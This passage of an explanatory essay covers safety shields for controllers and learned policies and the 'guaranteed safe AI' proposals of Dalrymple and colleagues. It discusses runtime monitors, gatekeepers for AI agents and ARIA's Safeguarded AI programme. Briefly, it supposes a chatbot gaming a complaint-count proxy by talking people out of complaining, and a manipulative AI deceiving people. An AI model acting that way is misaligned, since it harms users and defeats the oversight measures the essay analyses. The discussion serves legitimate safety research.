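faces, where C(p, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the p columns. With two columns per dimension, the limit is 8 faces for the two variables of a pendulum, 1,584 for the six of the quadrotor and almost 5 million for the twelve of a six-joint robot arm. Krasowski and colleagues considered the conversion too expensive for systems with more dimensions and planned versions that work with the columns directly.

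That has since become possible for one part of the problem. *Scalable Reachset-Conformant Identification of Linear Systems*, also from TUM, describes how to fit conformant models without computing the faces and still get the same optimal result. Lützow and colleagues now fit nonlinear models with linear programs that use the columns, and have applied them to data from an industrial robot with twelve state variables. Both methods are for building the model, which engineers can do ahead of time. They only have to test whether measured points lie in a set, whereas a running shield has the harder task of testing whether a whole reachable set does.

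Complex rules also require more computation. One established way to build a shield from temporal logic turns the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. According to the survey, the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, and the computation needed for each check grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Does a shield make a system too cautious?

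Every margin in the table above restricts what the follower can do, and the margins of a real system add up. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the safety function is too conservative, a car might just stand at the side of the road forever.

The strictness of a hard guarantee can have the same effect. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance, and so may block most actions. A shield could instead accept a small risk, for example by allowing bad states with a probability of at most 5%. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can be both safe and *maximally permissive*, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe enough.

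For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a dangerous one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous exit in only one room is within the limit, whichever room it is. A policy that takes it in both rooms has a 100% risk. The robot enters only one room per run, so the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee that the limit is met, the shield must block the dangerous exit in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was already within the limit.

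The same paper contains part of the reply. For absolute safety, a classical shield is maximally permissive relative to its model. Needless interventions must then come from a model that is too wide or a check that is too coarse, and engineers can improve both. For example, they could add the right-of-way rules that were missing on the drives near Munich. For probabilistic safety, Heck and colleagues build shields from records of earlier behaviour. These shields remain safe throughout and permit more as the records grow, though a permissive shield may need many records.

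### Does a shield need a model that nobody has?

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that existing shields typically require knowledge of how the system behaves in safety-relevant situations, a requirement "seldom met in practice". They propose learning a model of this behavior from data. For each action, they estimate a range of probabilities for what could happen next, wide enough to contain the true probabilities with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values in each range.

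The shield also keeps a risk budget. If the whole run may fail with a probability of at most 5%, the budget starts at 5%, and the shield permits only choices whose worst-case risk fits within what remains. As more data arrive, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that it permits exactly those policies that are safe in the worst case. The impossibility result doesn't apply to their shield because the policy must specify in advance how to divide the budget among the possible outcomes. In the two-room example, it would have to specify beforehand where to take the risk.

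A learned model therefore makes shielding possible where the survey would call hard guarantees inapplicable, but the guarantee is weaker in two ways. The system may still fail with up to the permitted probability, and there is a small chance that the ranges do not contain the true values, in which case the probability of failure may exceed that limit.

In Althoff's own applications, the objection is weaker for the model of the vehicle than for the model of other road users. Krasowski notes that a vehicle model is often available, or that engineers can estimate one from recorded trajectories. Other road users are harder to model because nobody knows what they will do next. A shield needs only limits on their behaviour, but drivers can break those limits.

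## What do these limits imply for proposals to prove advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want guarantees of this form for AI systems far more capable than a driving policy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave such proposals a common name and definition. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Althoff is not among them and has apparently made no public statement on guaranteed safe AI, so the comparison below with his work is an inference from his papers.

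*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides evidence that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects.

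Althoff's shields fit this description. The conformant model is the world model, the traffic rules are the specification, and the reachability check is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. On their scales, a car's shield would probably reach level 9 of 10 as a verifier, because it proves safety relative to its model. Its specification would reach only level 3 of 7, because traffic rules are hand-written and cover only limited safety properties. An AI that can do more than drive needs a broader specification, which makes an equally strong proof harder to obtain.

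### What the proposals share with a shield

Like a shield, the approach doesn't depend on how developers built the AI. If the verifier can establish that an output is acceptable, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat people much as Pek and Althoff treat other drivers. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier has to check all of the behaviours in that set.

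They also recommend a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can bring the AI to a safe state. Their example is a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off while the car is moving. Developers could also verify the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds, which is how a fail-safe manoeuvre works.

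A monitor can rescue a guarantee whose assumptions have failed. In the two-car example, the follower holds its speed for a second and hits the leader if the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. Suppose a monitor notices the hard braking after t seconds and makes the follower brake at once. The follower then needs a gap of

20t + 20² / (2 × 6) − 20² / (2 × 10) = 20t + 13.3 metres.

The vehicle has 30 metres, so it avoids the crash if the monitor reacts within 0.83 seconds. This works because the error shows up before the crash, while braking can still prevent it.

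### Are the rules simpler than the player?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a policy. For instance, the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Part of the case for shields is likewise that their models are simpler.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules describe everything that can happen on the board and define what counts as winning. A car's engineers have to measure some limits and interpret some laws, but the model stays small. If an AI mainly affects people, the model has to include them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They therefore use sets of possible behaviours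 instead. They call it an empirical question whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable in a given domain.

### From driving to writing code and persuading people

*SanDRA* (2025), by Lin, Illing and Althoff, applies reachability analysis to automated vehicles whose decisions come from a large language model. The model is far larger than the policies in the group's earlier experiments, but its decisions still control the motion of a car. The group's methods are much harder to transfer to a model that takes other kinds of action.

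| What a shield needs | Car | AI that writes code | AI that persuades people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Known physics with measurable limits | The rules of the programming language, and the machines the code runs on | How people react to what they read and hear |
| A manageable state | A few positions and speeds | Memory, files and connected systems | Beliefs and relationships |
| A horizon | Seconds | As long as anyone runs the code | Possibly years |
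| A fallback | A safe stop | Undoing the change, if its effects can still be reversed | A correction, which may not work |
| A specification | The car causes no accident | Correct behaviour, and no harmful use | No harm or deception |

Code is in one respect easier to verify than driving, because a program is already a formal object. If an AI writes a program to sort a list, the specification must require that the output be in order and that it contain the same items as the input. A proof of both requirements covers every possible list and stays valid permanently. If the engineer forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will meet the specification.

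A proof about code alone cannot show that the code is harmless, because that also depends on who runs it and whether the computer's owner agreed. Identical code that encrypts every file on a computer may be part of a backup tool or of ransomware.

With persuasion, even defining the set of possible behaviours is difficult. A shield for a car can assume that other drivers do only what is physically possible and legal, but there is no comparable limit on how a person might respond to a message. If the model allows every response, the verifier has to reject nearly every message, because almost any message could lead to a harmful response. Allowing only sensible responses makes the guarantee fail for the people a manipulative AI is most likely to affect. A car can also brake before a collision, whereas a monitor that notices the harm from a message a week later is too late to prevent it.

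Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to specify. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, since the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person and the situation. One could instead require that it never give advice it believes is harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. In borderline cases, people also disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

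Engineers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once an AI optimises against the proxy. A chatbot could reduce complaints by giving better advice or by talking people out of complaining. The better the AI is at finding gaps between the proxy and actual harm, the more accurate the specification has to be. Legal safety avoids much of this difficulty in driving because traffic law already covers much of the question of who is at fault, whereas no law defines harmful advice in similar detail.

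### Small errors over many steps

A guarantee can take some uncertainty about the model into account. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then satisfies the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even a flawless proof, with a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step, gives only that guarantee. The system may do much better in practice, because many errors in a model are harmless, but the formula doesn't account for that. To guarantee 99% over the same 1,000 steps, ε must be no more than about one in 100,000.

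The formula also assumes that ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the overall chance at each step and not how the errors cluster, they can guarantee no more than a 1 − nε chance of making no errors, which is zero in this example.

Verifying shorter stretches makes each proof easier but doesn't stop the errors from adding up. A car that decides once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes, so the same arithmetic applies to Althoff's shields. Car engineers can at least reduce ε by measuring. According to the conformance formula of Lützow and colleagues, they need about 5,000 recorded runs to bring the average chance of a miss down to 0.1% for a model with five adjustable limits, and about 500,000 runs for 0.001%.

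Those runs must match the conditions of later use, which is a serious problem for advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, from which nobody could have recorded 500,000 runs in advance, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also considers the weights of a large neural network intractable to reason about. That objection has less force against guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier can check the outputs without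 analyzing the weights.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the first objection with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

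Dickson is most sceptical that proofs can rule out threats involving biology or human minds. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reply to his essay objects that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens.

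Dalrymple and colleagues propose both. Their easier early targets include synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but they also describe an AI that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal. The first could work with a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine's software, though it would miss any pathogen not on the list.

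Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general doubt about world models by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because critics can dispute an explicit limit such as 8 m/s², and a monitor can watch for violations. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise treats the stated boundaries of a proof as the conditions that make it meaningful. But an explicit assumption can still be false. If nobody can estimate how likely it is to fail, the guarantee no longer provides a figure that applies to the real world, and it loses much of the advantage over ordinary testing that Dalrymple and colleagues claim for it.

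Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. But drug companies get their safety figures largely from clinical trials, which are a form of testing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that good predictions are possible, and the AI's predictions may be encoded in weights that nobody can audit. The attacker's task is also easier than the verifier's, because a manipulative AI can do great damage by succeeding with one person in ten, whereas a proof of safety has to cover all ten.

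### What AI-written proofs can and cannot settle

The defenders' most practical reply is that AI can do much of the work of writing proofs, which is slow by hand and takes rare skills. Checking a proof is far easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do it. People can therefore use a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker.

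Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but he didn't expect it to help much with modelling and specification until it became superintelligent. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of difficult research results, and they can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different results. An AI reviewer could well have noticed that an empty list satisfies the sorting specification.

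None of this shows that a model matches reality. The checker verifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so it would accept a proof based on the 8 m/s² limit even if every car could brake at 10 m/s². Somebody still has to measure how hard cars brake. For an AI that gives advice, somebody also has to decide what counts as harm.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work therefore lies in checking their premises. In May 2026, Ammann published *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme. She writes that as verification scales up, people must place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants new tools that help people audit both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also leaves open how much developers can rely on AI for this work, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the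 AI is.

### From guarding AI to proving software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme and has committed £59 million to it. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and his co-author Ammann succeeded him. The original plan, published in early 2024, resembled a shield for advanced AI. A "gatekeeper" would verify what an AI proposed to do, and successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

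In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he no longer saw much value in a dedicated team to develop AI for the programme, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA instead put the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

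ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects that will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding call is for machine-checked proofs of key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

These projects seek proofs about particular pieces of software and hardware, which is a much narrower goal than proving an advanced AI safe. Formal methods suit this goal well because engineers can often state a security property exactly, and the code they verify is the code that runs, apart from what the compiler and the hardware do to it. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with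 people on board. The obstacle was the effort of writing proofs, which grew too fast with the size of the system. AI could make the largest difference by reducing that effort.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Dickson asks how a customer can know that their machine is the one the proof describes, and Ammann lists the same question among the programme's open problems.

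Containing AI agents comes closest to the original idea of a gatekeeper. Engineers could, for example, prove that an agent can only open files and network connections on a permitted list, whatever model it runs. That would be a shield in Althoff's sense, with a specification that people can write down and check. The shield would not limit what the agent writes in the files it may open or what it tells the people it may contact.
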